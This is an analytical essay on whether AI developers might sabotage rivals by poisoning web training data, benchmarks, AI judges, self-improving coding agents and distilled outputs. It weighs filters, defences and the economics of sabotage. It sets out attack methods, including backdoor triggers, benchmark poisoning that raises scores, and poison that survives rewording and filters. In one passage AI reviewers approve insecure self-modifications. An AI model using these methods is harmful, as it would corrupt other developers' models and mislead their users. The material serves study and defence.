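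Even damage that needs no trigger can therefore escape the usual tests, probably because it affects few of their questions. Such damage might be useful to a saboteur who wanted to hurt a rival's customers, but it wouldn't lower the rival's ranking. A specialised test could reveal the damage if its questions covered the poisoned subject closely enough.

To lower a model's scores generally, a saboteur would have to weaken it in many subjects. In each subject, the false text would compete with a large amount of correct text, with no rare trigger to set it apart. Models already learn a great deal despite training on a web full of honest mistakes. In the agent experiments, 100 million tokens of poison had no visible effect on general ability, although that poison wasn't designed to reduce it.

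If broad damage required even 0.1% of a 15-trillion-token training run, the saboteur would need this many documents to survive filtering:

15 trillion × 0.001 = 15 billion tokens

15 billion ÷ 1,680 ≈ 8.9 million documents

The 0.1% figure is an assumption taken from the backdoor experiments, and the real figure could be much higher. The amount of poisoned text needed would also grow with the size of the training run, unlike the 250 documents.

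### Activists who already poison the web

Some opponents of AI are trying to cause this kind of broad damage. Poison Fountain, the source of deliberately faulty text and code described earlier, launched in January 2026. According to Futurism, a source told The Register, a technology news site, that the project's members work for major US AI companies. If so, people inside the industry are already poisoning shared data, but to protest AI in general. Nothing in Futurism's report suggests that an employer is using the project against a competitor.

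Nobody appears to have measured any effect of Poison Fountain on a model, and Futurism says the project could in theory do damage if it grew large enough. *Anti-AI in the Wild* found 564 documents from such projects in Common Crawl. That is more than the 250 that planted a backdoor, but it doesn't mean there are enough to damage a model, because the 250 all taught one response to one trigger. Mistakes scattered over many subjects don't reinforce each other in the same way.

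Activists have had more visible success with AI search. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes r/poison, a Reddit community that had gained 46,000 followers since January. According to the article, misinformation groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to include the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes another case, in which a journalist spent 20 minutes writing a false article about tech reporters who excel at eating hot dogs. Less than 24 hours after it went up, leading chatbots were repeating its claims. That is far too fast for pretraining, so the chatbots almost certainly found the page through a web search. The DuckDuckGo summary probably went wrong in the same way.

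Such incidents can embarrass a company, but as with the misleading pages that fool agents during tests, the model itself hasn't changed.

### Filtering out the poison

A filter that misses some poisoned documents is still useful, because it forces a saboteur to plant more of them. If 250 documents have to get through, the saboteur needs to plant 2,500 when the filter removes 90% of poisoned documents, and 25,000 when it removes 99%. A well-funded company might still be able to plant that many.

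Filters work best on poison that looks strange. Zhang and colleagues point out that a perplexity filter could catch gibberish but would probably miss false claims in fluent English. In the agent experiments, documents that stated the malicious rule in ordinary prose were harder to filter and more effective than documents that imitated a chatbot's conversations. Deduplication also does little to help, because a saboteur can make every document different.

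Having a language model rewrite web text before training seems to defend better against backdoors. In Graf and colleagues' test, only 1.2% of documents with a gibberish backdoor kept both the trigger and the gibberish. If a developer rewrote all its text this way, about 21,000 poisoned documents would have to reach the rewriting stage for 250 to keep both. In documents meant to make a model comply with harmful requests, the harmful content survived 70% of the time, but the trigger survived only 6.7% of the time. Rewriting takes computing time, though, and it preserves most false claims.

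Knowing the filters may not help an attacker much, at least with comments. Graf and colleagues had an AI model reword planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from public filtering tools, and found no significant improvement in survival. They propose three further defences:

- removing readers' comments from pages, or filtering them separately
- giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, which make up at most about 23% of the pages with comments
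- comparing copies of a page from different crawls and treating new comments as a higher risk.

Website owners could also require accounts or limit how often people post. WordPress, a common tool for building websites, runs about 85% of the pages with comments, so better protection there would make a large difference. But none of this would stop a saboteur from publishing on its own websites. Developers could prefer sources they trust, though they would lose useful text from unknown ones.

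### Removing or containing the damage

Further training on clean data may help a poisoned model, but a developer can't rely on it. Clean post-training removed most of the company bias in Graf and colleagues' larger models, but the gibberish backdoor in the 2024 study and the malicious command in the agent experiments still worked afterward. Retraining from scratch on clean data would remove the poison completely, but that is extremely expensive for a large model, and the developer would first have to find the poisoned documents.

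A developer can also limit what a poisoned model can do. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, asking a person to approve risky ones, and keeping the agent in an isolated environment. These measures can stop a malicious command even if nobody knows the trigger.

False answers are harder to block, because software has to recognise that they are false. Alber and colleagues built a checker that compares a model's medical claims with a database of known medical relationships. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, it caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. Few other subjects are likely to have such a good database.

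Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers test how vulnerable their own models are by planting harmless backdoors in large training runs, in different amounts, and checking which ones remain at the end. This would show whether a few hundred documents are enough to poison a model at commercial scale, which outside researchers can't afford to test.

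## Poison in benchmarks, datasets and outputs that rivals adopt

Most text that a saboteur plants on the open web never reaches a rival's training data, because crawlers miss the page or filters discard it. The saboteur could avoid this by offering something the rival chooses to take, such as a training dataset, a benchmark, or a model whose answers are worth copying. A developer that downloads a dataset gets every poisoned example in it. The developer will probably use the dataset in post-training, where a few hundred examples can change a model's behaviour.

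This also lets the saboteur target rivals more precisely. A public dataset mainly attracts developers who want their models to improve at the task it covers, and poison in a model's answers mostly affects people who collect those answers. But the rival has to want what the saboteur offers and trust whoever seems to be offering it.

### Datasets that raise a benchmark score

Poisoned data is more attractive if it is also useful. Wu and colleagues designed a family of attacks called BenchDoor, in which training on the poisoned data plants a backdoor and also raises the model's score on a benchmark. For an attack to count as successful, the backdoor had to work on most new inputs that contained the trigger, and this difference had to be greater than zero:

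benchmark gain = score after training on the data − score without the data

The gain gives developers a reason to adopt the data.

The researchers tested five scenarios, which differ in what the attacker poisons and what the developer trains on. They used two small models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B and Google's Gemma 3 4B, and three tasks. One task was MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. In TweetEval Sentiment, the model labels social media posts as positive, negative or neutral. FalseReject measures how often a model answers harmless requests on sensitive topics instead of refusing them. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the six combinations of model and task:

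| What the attacker poisons | What the developer trains on | Benchmark gain (points) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training dataset | The dataset | 2.3 to 37.3 | 91.7% to 100% |
| The test items | The test items | 19.4 to 53.2 | 87.3% to 100% |
| The test items | Reworded test items | 19.2 to 42.8 | 94.3% to 100% |
| The test items | Reworded test items, without close copies | 17.5 to 42.1 | 90.3% to 100% |
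| A training dataset, with a matching cue in the test | The dataset | 14.8 to 46.8 | 82.3% to 100% |

In the matching-cue scenario, the developer properly keeps its training and test data separate, but the attacker controls both and has put the same cue in each. On MMLU and TweetEval, the cue reveals the correct answers, so the model learns to rely on it and gets a nearly perfect score.

The score rose in all 30 combinations. Poison made up 5% of the training data for MMLU, 10% for TweetEval and 2% for FalseReject (only 266 examples). The FalseReject backdoor would probably harm a rival most. It made the model refuse harmless requests about certain health topics, even though a developer would adopt this data to reduce such refusals.

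Poisoning only a training dataset seems the most realistic option for a saboteur, because it works on developers that follow the rules and doesn't require control of a benchmark. Score gains from this approach ranged from 2.3 points on MMLU to 37.3 on FalseReject, and adding more poison reduced them. A clean dataset of similar quality would therefore probably raise scores more. For the poisoned dataset to compete, the saboteur would have to give the rival a lot of useful data along with the backdoor.

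When the attacker poisoned the test items, much of the gain came from the leak itself. Models that trained directly on the MMLU and TweetEval items scored 99% to 100%, partly because the poisoned benchmark counted the attacker's wrong answers as correct. The wrong answer key also penalises models that have never seen the items. Without extra training, Qwen2.5-3B scored 61.3% on the clean MMLU questions but 58.7% on the poisoned version. A saboteur that ran a benchmark could lower every honest competitor's score this way and train its own model to give the expected answers. However, anyone who checked a public answer key could find the errors, and OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks show that developers sometimes check.

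### Rewording, filters and the limits of the experiments

Rewording the test items before training did not remove the backdoor. Wu and colleagues had three commercial AI models reword MMLU questions that contained different kinds of trigger. Rare strings and invisible characters almost always disappeared, but triggers that were part of a question's format or subject survived in at least 99.5% of cases. Discarding the rewordings closest to the original questions also made little difference, because that step is designed to detect leaked test items rather than poison.

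The attack was much less effective in preference training, in which a developer shows the model pairs of answers and trains it to favour the better one. When the researchers poisoned 10% of the pairs for two other models, the backdoor's success rate rose from 1% to 30% in Pythia-2.8B and from 1% to 7% in Qwen2.5-7B. Both models learned to rate the attacker's answer above the alternative in almost all the poisoned training pairs, but this only partly affected what they wrote in response to new prompts.

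Two standard filters missed nearly all the poison. One flags text with unusually high perplexity, on the assumption that poison looks strange. At a setting that wrongly flagged no more than 5% of clean examples, it caught 2.8% of the poisoned MMLU items and none in the other two tasks. The other filter trains a model on the suspect data and flags the examples whose answers the model predicts worst, but the poisoned examples were usually more predictable than the clean ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that flagging the most predictable examples instead may help. For TweetEval and FalseReject, this would have separated poisoned from clean examples almost perfectly. But such a filter might also discard many simple, clean examples, and an attacker who knew about it could write less predictable poison.

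Wu and colleagues ran each combination only once, so it is unclear how much the results depend on chance. They also did not measure whether any developer would adopt the data. A large company may care more about a provider's reputation than about a few extra points, or prefer to make its own data. They supplied the poison directly, so they did not test whether it would still work after passing through a web crawl.

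A saboteur could get around the problem of reputation by publishing under another name or funding a project that appears independent. Developers do not always know who has paid for a benchmark. Wu and colleagues mention that Epoch AI did not disclose OpenAI's funding of its FrontierMath benchmark until after OpenAI had announced a result on it. Nothing in their account suggests that anyone tampered with the questions.

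### Agents that rewrite themselves

Some experimental coding agents improve themselves by attempting a benchmark, studying their mistakes, and rewriting their own tools and instructions, while the language model inside the agent stays the same. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) tested whether a poisoned benchmark could make such agents write insecure code in their later work. The title refers to a 1984 lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson, who described how someone could tamper with a compiler, the program that turns source code into working software, so that it would put the same backdoor into every later version of itself.

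The researchers' main benchmark had five programming tasks that an agent could pass only by switching off a check that a website is genuine. Code without this check works normally on ordinary websites, but an eavesdropper could impersonate the site and intercept the data. After the agents had gone through several rounds of self-improvement, the researchers gave each one ten ordinary tasks, three times each, and counted how many of each agent's 30 solutions lacked the check.

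Two of the systems, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and Hyperagents, produced insecure code in all 30 solutions in every poisoned run. SICA did so with both models the researchers ran it on, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hyperagents ran only on Sonnet 4.5. With a clean version of the benchmark, neither system produced any insecure solutions.

The attack did not work on the original Darwin Gödel Machine, whose internal prompt was to make general improvements rather than fixes for particular tasks. Roesner and Kohno changed that prompt, which a real attacker could not do. With the new prompt and Qwen, all 30 solutions were insecure in both runs, but with Sonnet 4.5 or gpt-oss-120b, none were.

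Some kinds of poison didn't work, and the researchers dropped several early on. A later benchmark that targeted a different security check partly succeeded. It led to insecure code in 15 of 48 solutions from SICA, 35 from Hyperagents and 43 from the modified Darwin Gödel Machine.

To see whether the damage would last, they took one poisoned agent from each system and had it continue improving itself on other benchmarks. This table shows how many of 30 solutions were still insecure afterwards:

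| System | Clean version of the benchmark | General security benchmark | Benchmark built to remove this poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine (changed prompt) | 28 | 27 | 8 |
| SICA | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Hyperagents | 30 | 30 | 0 |

The clean benchmark had almost no effect on the agents because it did not penalise insecure code. The general security benchmark had almost no effect either, although the researchers had added a task about the missing check. Only a benchmark that resembled the poisoned one and penalised the fault made a large difference, and a developer would have to know about the poison to build one. Even that benchmark removed the harmful instructions completely only from Hyperagents.

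Automated review was unreliable. SICA has three AI reviewers that examine each proposed change, and they approved the harmful ones. The researchers then added a fourth reviewer, told to veto anything insecure. It approved the first harmful proposal, reasoning that the tests required it, but insisted on a safer version in the next round.

A commercial developer would probably be harder to attack. These agents were research prototypes, and each result comes from only one or two runs. The benchmarks contained only poisoned tasks, so a few among hundreds of ordinary ones might have no effect. Companies also have people check their code. Roesner and Kohno note that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes much of its own later versions, but humans review them. The harmful changes here were in readable instructions and tools, unlike a backdoor in a model's parameters, and ordinary security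 software could have spotted them. A successful attack would hurt the rival's customers rather than its benchmark scores, since the poisoned agents did well on the benchmark that had corrupted them.

### Poisoned judges

Some benchmarks have no fixed answers, so evaluators use another AI model to judge the responses. In *BADJUDGE*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) poisoned 10% of the data used to train a judge that gave scores from 1 to 5. Before the poisoning, the judge already gave a competitor's model the lowest score in 64% to 81% of cases. This rose to 95% to 100% when the attacker could control the scores in the training data.

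The attack also required the competitor's answers to contain the trigger. The researchers assumed that the competitor had downloaded tampered model parameters from the attacker, which they acknowledge is less practical. A saboteur could more easily put the trigger in its own model's answers and teach the judge to reward it. When the attacker fully controlled the judge's training data, this raised the attacker's average score from 1.5 to 4.9. When it could only plant text, as someone posting on the web could, its model got the top score in at most 1.25% of cases.

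The researchers also found a defence that takes little compute. Averaging the parameters of two judges, both poisoned, cut the success rate of the strongest attack from 93.8% to zero.

### Outputs that rivals copy

A rival might also train on the outputs of another company's model, a practice called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling its Claude models without permission. It alleged that they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges: over 13 million by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and over 150,000 by DeepSeek.

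Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms. It expressed high confidence in each case, but it published only a summary of its evidence, and the companies it accused are its competitors. Anthropic also says it detected MiniMax's campaign while it was under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax reportedly switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

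If this account is right, Anthropic had a direct way to alter a competitor's training data. It could in principle have sent altered answers only to the suspicious accounts, which would have been far more precise than poisoning a shared crawl. Innocent customers might still have received altered answers, because the services that resold access to Claude mixed the suspicious requests with unrelated ones.

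Companies that copy models often want the reasoning, the written steps that a model produces on the way to an answer. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, developed a way to make those steps less useful for training. A model writes by choosing one token at a time, and it normally favours the most probable ones. With antidistillation sampling, it also favours tokens that would harm a model trained on them:

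token score = log(probability) ÷ τ + λ × estimated harm

A token with a higher score is more likely to appear. The temperature, τ, controls randomness, and λ sets how much weight the estimated harm gets. The developer can't know what model a copyist will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in and estimates how training on each possible token would change that model's errors on a set of reasoning problems.

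The researchers tested this with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student. On MMLU, the teacher scored 72%, and a student trained on its normal output scored 52%. A version of the method that lowered the teacher's score by about 4 points reduced the student's to 40%. Making the teacher's choices more random, without the harm estimate, lowered the teacher's score by the same amount but left the student at about 52%. In another comparison, the teacher's accuracy fell from 90% to 89%, while the student's fell from 65% to 56%.

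When the method put more weight on harm, the student did worse than it would have without copying, while the teacher still scored 70%. A developer could use the method to reduce what a copyist gains or to make the copyist's model worse. In these experiments, the method roughly doubled the computing needed to produce each answer, though a smaller stand-in would reduce the extra computing.

Paying customers might not accept less accurate answers. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues (2026) also found that antidistillation sampling often produced ungrammatical text, which could alert a copyist. Their alternative, TraceGuard, removes some of the sentences in which the model plans its work or reconsiders a step. Earlier research had found that such sentences influence the final answer more than routine calculations do. TraceGuard removes them only after the model has finished,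 so the answers stay the same.

The table compares the mildest and strongest versions of both methods that they tested on MATH, with the same teacher and student:

| Method | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered reasoning | 66.9% | 20.9% |
| TraceGuard, mildest | 66.9% | 18.3% |
| TraceGuard, strongest | 66.9% | 15.8% |
| Antidistillation sampling, mildest | 60.0% | 16.2% |
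| Antidistillation sampling, strongest | 46.9% | 14.3% |

Across all its tests, TraceGuard lowered students' scores by 0.15 to 11 points compared with students that copied unaltered reasoning. This doesn't show that a rival would have done better by not copying at all. The strongest version also removed about a third of the text on MATH, leaving customers with an incomplete account of how the model reached its answer. The method finds important sentences by looking for typical phrases, so it would fail on a model that doesn't use those phrases.

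Both studies used small models and trained the students only on the teacher's outputs. A large developer would mix copied text with a lot of other data, which would probably weaken the effect.

A company can also withhold its model's reasoning. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data copyists collected by around 90% to 99%. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), these safeguards restrict access to Claude's reasoning. Restricting access makes copying less useful but puts nothing harmful into the copyist's data.

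### The fake tools in Claude Code

The clearest sign that a major developer has considered poisoning its own outputs comes from the source code of Claude Code, which Anthropic accidentally exposed in a routine update on 31 March 2026. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* reports that a debugging file in the update pointed to an archive of nearly 2,000 files, and that people copied the code widely within hours.

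Developers who studied Claude Code's code base found a switch for inserting fake tool definitions. They interpreted it as a way to spoil the data of anyone recording Claude Code's activity to train a competing model. A tool definition tells an agent about an action it can take, such as opening a file or running a command, so a model trained on recordings with fake definitions might learn to use tools that don't exist.

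The leaked code does not establish whether Anthropic ever used the switch. It shows that Claude Code could request fake tools from Anthropic's servers, but not how the servers responded. Anthropic could also turn the feature on or off remotely, so it may have been in the program without being active. If the servers had simply added fake tools to the real ones, Claude might have tried to use them and customers would have seen errors, so the feature may have worked in some less obvious way.

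Anthropic told Axios that the leak was a packaging mistake caused by human error and that it had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. The statement did not mention the switch. In its February announcement, the company had said it was developing safeguards to make its models' outputs less useful for illicit distillation without making them worse for legitimate customers. Fake tools would fit that description, but so would many other measures, including the later restrictions on Claude's reasoning.

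One can see such a switch as a defence of property. A company that copies Claude without permission is taking something Anthropic spent a lot of money to develop, and it can avoid the poison by not copying. The fake tools would also be in Anthropic's own product rather than in a shared source such as Common Crawl or Wikipedia.

But the switch could also harm competition. It appears designed to make a competitor's model worse, which would hurt that model's users even though they copied nothing. Anthropic itself describes distillation as a widely used and legitimate method, and some people may record their own sessions for purposes its terms allow. If they publish those recordings, other developers' crawlers could collect them, and the fake tools would end up in the shared data after all.

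Poisoning outputs is easier to call defence if it only removes the benefit of copying than if it leaves the copyist worse off than before. It also matters whether the company warns that its outputs may contain false material, since a warning lets others decide whether to take the risk. But a warning would also prompt copyists to check their data, so a company that wants the poison to work has a reason to keep it secret.

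## When sabotage would pay

If customers pay a developer only for how good its own model is, the developer has no reason to harm its rivals' models. Suppose a hospital buys every model that answers at least 95% of its test questions correctly. A developer whose model reaches 95% makes the sale whatever its rivals score, so it would waste any money it spent on sabotaging them. If the hospital instead buys only the best model, a developer can win the sale either by improving its own model or by making the others worse. AI developers sell to both kinds of customer, those who need a model that is good enough and those who want the best one.

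Economists have studied this problem mostly in workplaces. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, considered firms that reward workers for doing better than their colleagues. A bigger reward for coming first gives workers more reason to work harder, but also to undermine each other. He concluded that such firms should narrow the pay gaps somewhat to reduce uncooperative behaviour.

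### How people behave when rank decides the reward

Saboteurs hide what they do, so much of the evidence comes from experiments. Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, ran one with 336 students in groups of four. One student in each group acted as the employer and set the prizes. The other three each chose an amount of effort and an amount of sabotage, and whoever had the highest output got the larger prize:

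output = own effort + luck − sabotage by the other two

Sabotage cost the student s²/20, where s is the amount, so each extra unit cost more than the last. A student who cared only about money would add sabotage until the next unit cost as much as it was expected to bring in. Luck varied evenly over a range of 120 units, so between evenly matched students one more unit of sabotage raised the chance of winning by 1/120. If Δ is the gap between the winner's and losers' prizes, the best amount of sabotage is therefore:

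Δ ÷ 120 = s ÷ 10, so s = Δ ÷ 12

This means sabotage should rise by 0.083 for every unit added to the prize gap. It rose by 0.041, about half as much. Effort also rose less than predicted, by 0.110 instead of 0.292. The students sabotaged less when the instructions called it "sabotage" than when they used a neutral label, so some probably held back for moral reasons. Such reluctance may protect a company's rivals less well, since a company needs only a few people willing to commit sabotage.

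The experiment in *Tournaments and Office Politics* (Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm, 2007) used real work. In groups of eight, 160 students spent half an hour preparing letters and addressing the envelopes, then counted and rated each other's output. A postal worker also counted and rated the output as a neutral check. Some students earned only $1 per envelope, adjusted for quality. Others earned the same rate and could also win a $25 bonus for the highest output. In one version of this tournament, the students' ratings of each other helped decide who won the bonus.

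Students who were paid by the envelope counted their colleagues' output correctly in almost 80% of cases. In the tournament, this fell below 60% even when the counts didn't affect anyone's pay, and below 50% when they did. Students mainly undercounted colleagues who had produced more than them, and would typically report a lead of four envelopes as three. The threat of sabotage also discouraged work. Average output, adjusted for quality, was 11.1 envelopes when students were paid by the envelope, 12.3 in the tournament without sabotage and 9.6 in the tournament with it.

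Professional workers behaved similarly in a field experiment in India (Dugar and Kamei, 2025, *Pay Inequity and Peer Dynamics*). In the main part, 540 vegetable packers competed in groups of three, and each group always shared 1,400 rupees. In the most equal version, the winner got 600 rupees and the others 400 each. In the least equal, the winner got 1,000 and the others 200 each. When the packers judged each other's work, sabotage rose sharply with the pay gap, and most of them preferred the more equal version when given a choice. When an outside expert judged the work, nearly all of them preferred the less equal one.

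Outside evaluators play the expert's role for AI models. They stop a developer from misreporting a rival's score, but not from planting text that affects that score.

There is also evidence that companies plant text to harm each other. In *Promotional Reviews*, Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014) compared reviews of the same hotels on TripAdvisor, where anyone could post, and Expedia, where only customers could. They argued that independent hotels whose owners had no others gained most from fake reviews, and that branded chain hotels whose owners had several gained least. Hotels near those with the most to gain had more negative reviews on TripAdvisor relative to Expedia. The researchers inferred fake reviews from this pattern and did not catch anyone posting them.

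Planting text to harm a rival's AI model is much less direct than posting a bad review of a rival hotel. A single bad review lowers the rival's rating immediately and doesn't harm the hotel that wrote it. Text planted in a shared crawl may never enter the rival's training data, and it may end up in the saboteur's own.

### Raising a rival's costs

Sabotage can also pay without changing anyone's rank. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Salop and Scheffman described how a company can profit by making its competitors' business more expensive, for example by supporting a product standard that is cheap for it to meet but expensive for them. They compared this with predatory pricing, selling at a loss in the hope of driving a competitor out. Raising rivals' costs doesn't require that loss, and the company doesn't have to wait for anyone to leave the market. Its rivals produce less, so it can charge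 more or sell more straight away. Their follow-up, *Cost-Raising Strategies* (1987), added that the company doesn't necessarily need market power in the usual sense.

The 1983 model has one large company that sets the price and many small ones that follow it. The strategy pays if it raises the price the large company can charge, at its current level of sales, by more than it raises that company's own average cost. When customers' demand doesn't otherwise change, the price rise is:

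price rise = rise in rivals' cost per extra unit ÷ (1 + D ÷ (m × S))

Here D measures how strongly customers cut their purchases when the price rises, S measures how strongly the rivals expand their output in response to the same rise, and m is the rivals' market share. Suppose the rivals' cost per unit rises by $1, they have half the market, D is 1 and S is 2. The price rises by 1 ÷ (1 + 1 ÷ (0.5 × 2)) = $0.50, so the strategy pays if the large company's average cost rises by less than $0.50.

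It is unclear how well this describes AI, because the leading developers compete with other large companies and their models are not identical. A more serious problem is that most of the costs that poisoning imposes on a rival would probably be fixed. Cleaning a training set or retraining a model costs the same however many customers later use the model, so it gives the rival little reason to raise its prices. Hviid and Olczak write in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that research on this strategy has traditionally focused on variable costs, which grow with output.

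Some defences against poisoning do add variable costs. A developer that has to check every command its agent issues pays for those checks each time somebody uses the agent. Fixed costs can also matter to small developers. Salop and Scheffman note that a large enough rise in average costs can make some firms leave a market and stop others from entering. A saboteur might therefore do more damage to a start-up, or to a group that prepares open datasets, than to the big rival it is most worried about.

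### An illustration with five developers

The numbers in this example are invented, and only show how the gains and losses compare. Five equally strong developers compete for a prize worth V, such as the extra business that goes to the leader of a ranking. Each developer's chance of winning is its share of the total strength:

chance of winning = own strength ÷ everyone's strength added together

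In economics, a contest success function is a rule that turns contestants' efforts into their chances of winning. The survey *The theory of contests* applies the idea to sabotage as well as to lawsuits and wars.

If every developer has a strength of 1, each has a 20% chance. Now suppose one of them plants text that weakens the other four by 5% and has no effect on its own model:

1 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.95) = 1 ÷ 4.8 ≈ 20.83%

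The saboteur's chance has risen by 0.83 percentage points, so the sabotage is worth 0.83% of V. Suppose that the saboteur would lose an amount equal to V if somebody caught it, and that it has no other costs. The sabotage then pays only if the chance of being caught is below about 0.83%. This table gives the result for less favourable cases too:

| Who loses strength | Saboteur's chance of winning | Pays only if the chance of being caught is below |
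|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no sabotage) | 20% | – |
| All four rivals lose 5% | 20.83% | 0.83% |
| All four rivals lose 5%, the saboteur loses 2.5% | 20.42% | 0.42% |
| All five developers lose 5% | 20% | It never pays |
| One rival loses 5% | 20.20% | 0.20% |

Even in the best case, the saboteur has to be more than 99% sure of not being caught. The real threshold for the chance of being caught could be lower than in the best case, because developers release new models so often that a lead in a ranking may last only weeks, while a reputation for sabotage could last for years. If the loss from being caught were ten times V, the best-case threshold would fall to about 0.08%.

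Sabotage could also shrink the prize, V, for everyone if poisoned models make customers trust AI less in general. Even in the best case, a 4% fall in V would cancel the whole gain (20.83% × 0.96 ≈ 20%).

However, this rule may greatly understate what sabotage is worth in a close race. It gives a slightly stronger developer only a slightly better chance, whereas a ranking puts the highest score first even if the margin is one point. One way to represent this is to raise each developer's strength to a high power before calculating the shares. With the tenth power, which is an arbitrary choice, the best case becomes:

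1 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.95¹⁰) ≈ 29.5%

The gain is now 9.5 points, so the sabotage would be worthwhile if the chance of being caught were no more than 9.5%. The conclusion that sabotage is hardly ever worthwhile therefore depends heavily on how much a small difference in quality matters. But if the saboteur suffers the full damage itself, its chance is still exactly 20%, whatever the power.

### Gains to bystanders

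When the saboteur weakens only one rival, that rival's chance of winning falls from 20% to 19.19%. The other four developers, including the saboteur, each gain 0.20 of the 0.81 percentage points it loses. The three bystanders gain as much as the saboteur without planting anything or risking exposure, so each developer would prefer that another do the sabotage.

Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, found the same problem in lobbying contests, where competitors spend money to win a favour such as a government licence. Because harming one rival also benefits the others, Konrad concluded that sabotage is a "small number" phenomenon. In the illustration, weakening one rival developer by 5% raises the saboteur's chance of winning by 1.28 percentage points if it is the only rival, but by just 0.05 points if it is one of nine.

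Experiments have not tested this very well. Harbring and Irlenbusch report that the number of contestants had virtually no effect on behaviour in their earlier work. But Carpenter and colleagues point out that in nearly all the experiments published by 2007, an act of sabotage reduced every other contestant's output at once. In those experiments, no rival was left unharmed to share the gain.

A shared crawl is more like those experiments than like Konrad's contests, because text planted there can reach every rival that uses the crawl. The gain therefore shrinks more slowly as the number of developers grows. With nine rivals, weakening all of them by 5% raises the saboteur's chance by 0.47 percentage points, about nine times as much as weakening one. Rivals that avoid or filter out the text become bystanders. If only two of the four rivals in the illustration are affected, the saboteur and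 the two unaffected rivals each have a 20.41% chance.

A saboteur that attacks one rival gives most of the gain to its other competitors, while one that attacks all its rivals is more likely to damage its own model.

### Harm to the saboteur's own model

The saboteur's big advantage is that it knows which pages it planted. It can keep a list and remove them from its own training data, which no rival can do. If this filter worked perfectly, the saboteur would be in the best case in the table.

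Over time, though, the text can come back in forms that aren't on the list. Other websites may copy the pages, and people may reword or translate them. Open datasets may include the text, and the saboteur might later download one for its own post-training. Rivals' models may learn from the text and repeat it in answers that users post online. *Data Laundering* showed that even a benchmark's answers can pass from one model to another through training questions that look clean.

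For small effects, the saboteur's gain is roughly:

gain ≈ (1 − h) × d × (n − 1) ÷ n²

Here d is the damage to each rival's strength, h is the fraction of that damage the saboteur suffers, and n is the number of developers. With five developers, 5% damage to each rival and no damage to the saboteur, the formula gives 0.8 points, close to the exact 0.83. If the saboteur suffers a fifth of the damage, its gain falls by a fifth.

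But a saboteur that filters 80% of the planted text out of its own training data will not necessarily prevent 80% of the damage to its model. In the gibberish experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents planted the backdoor about as reliably as 500, while 100 failed to plant it. If 500 poisoned documents would otherwise reach the saboteur's data, removing half of them might not help at all. The saboteur knows the trigger, so it can test its model for the backdoor. False claims spread over many subjects would be harder to check for, because the saboteur would have to keep track of all of them and look for subtler changes.

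The saboteur could also keep its next model clean by collecting its own training text before planting the poison, or by training on old Common Crawl archives, which nobody can change. But later models would need newer text to know about recent events, and by then copies of the poison may have spread.

A saboteur that leaks test items has a different problem, because the leak helps its rivals first. If the leak makes its four rivals appear 5% stronger, the saboteur's chance falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 4 × 1.05) ≈ 19.23%. It has to recover that loss after somebody exposes the leak. If evaluators then drop the benchmark, the saboteur also loses any good result of its own, a way to compare versions of its model, and whatever it spent preparing for the test. It would have least to lose on a benchmark where it already does badly.

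### Conditions that favour sabotage

Sabotage would probably be most tempting in a contest with few competitors and one prize worth much more than the rest. A large government contract with two bidders might fit this description better than the general chatbot market. With only one rival, sabotage would affect no other bidder, and a small loss of quality in the rival's model could decide the winner. Rankings matter less when customers can choose several models for different tasks, since a developer in third place may still have a good business.

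A developer that is about to lose its lead also has a stronger motive, because delaying a rival by a few months would protect its existing income. But poisoning a rival's pretraining data is too slow, since the saboteur might have to start before anyone knew which model would take the lead. Misleading pages would work faster, but only until evaluators blocked them.

A developer in serious financial trouble might also take more risks. The illustration assumes the saboteur has a reputation worth V to lose, which may not be true of a company that expects to close. But such a company may not survive long enough to benefit from damage that takes a year to appear.

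A developer that hardly uses the shared crawl could poison it with little risk to its own model. Such a developer might train mainly on text it has licensed or produced itself, or work in a language that its rivals' main data doesn't cover. This probably describes few leading developers now, because the open web holds so much knowledge, but the risk of sabotage would grow if some of them stopped depending on it.

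### Cheaper ways to move up

For most developers, improving their own model looks like a better investment than sabotage. In the illustration, a developer that makes its model 5% stronger raises its chance to 1.05 ÷ 5.05 ≈ 20.79%, almost as much as if it had weakened all four rivals by 5%. Sabotage does worse in the other cases. Weakening one rival by 5% helps the developer as much as improving its own model by about 1.3%. If weakening all four rivals by 5% also weakens the saboteur by 2.5%, the sabotage is worth an improvement of about 2.6%.

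Improving its own model also brings a developer customers who don't care about rankings, and the developer can build on the improvement in its next model. Leading developers already spend heavily on research, so another percent of improvement may be expensive. But they know how to improve a model by spending more, and nobody has shown that planted web text can weaken four commercial models by 5%.

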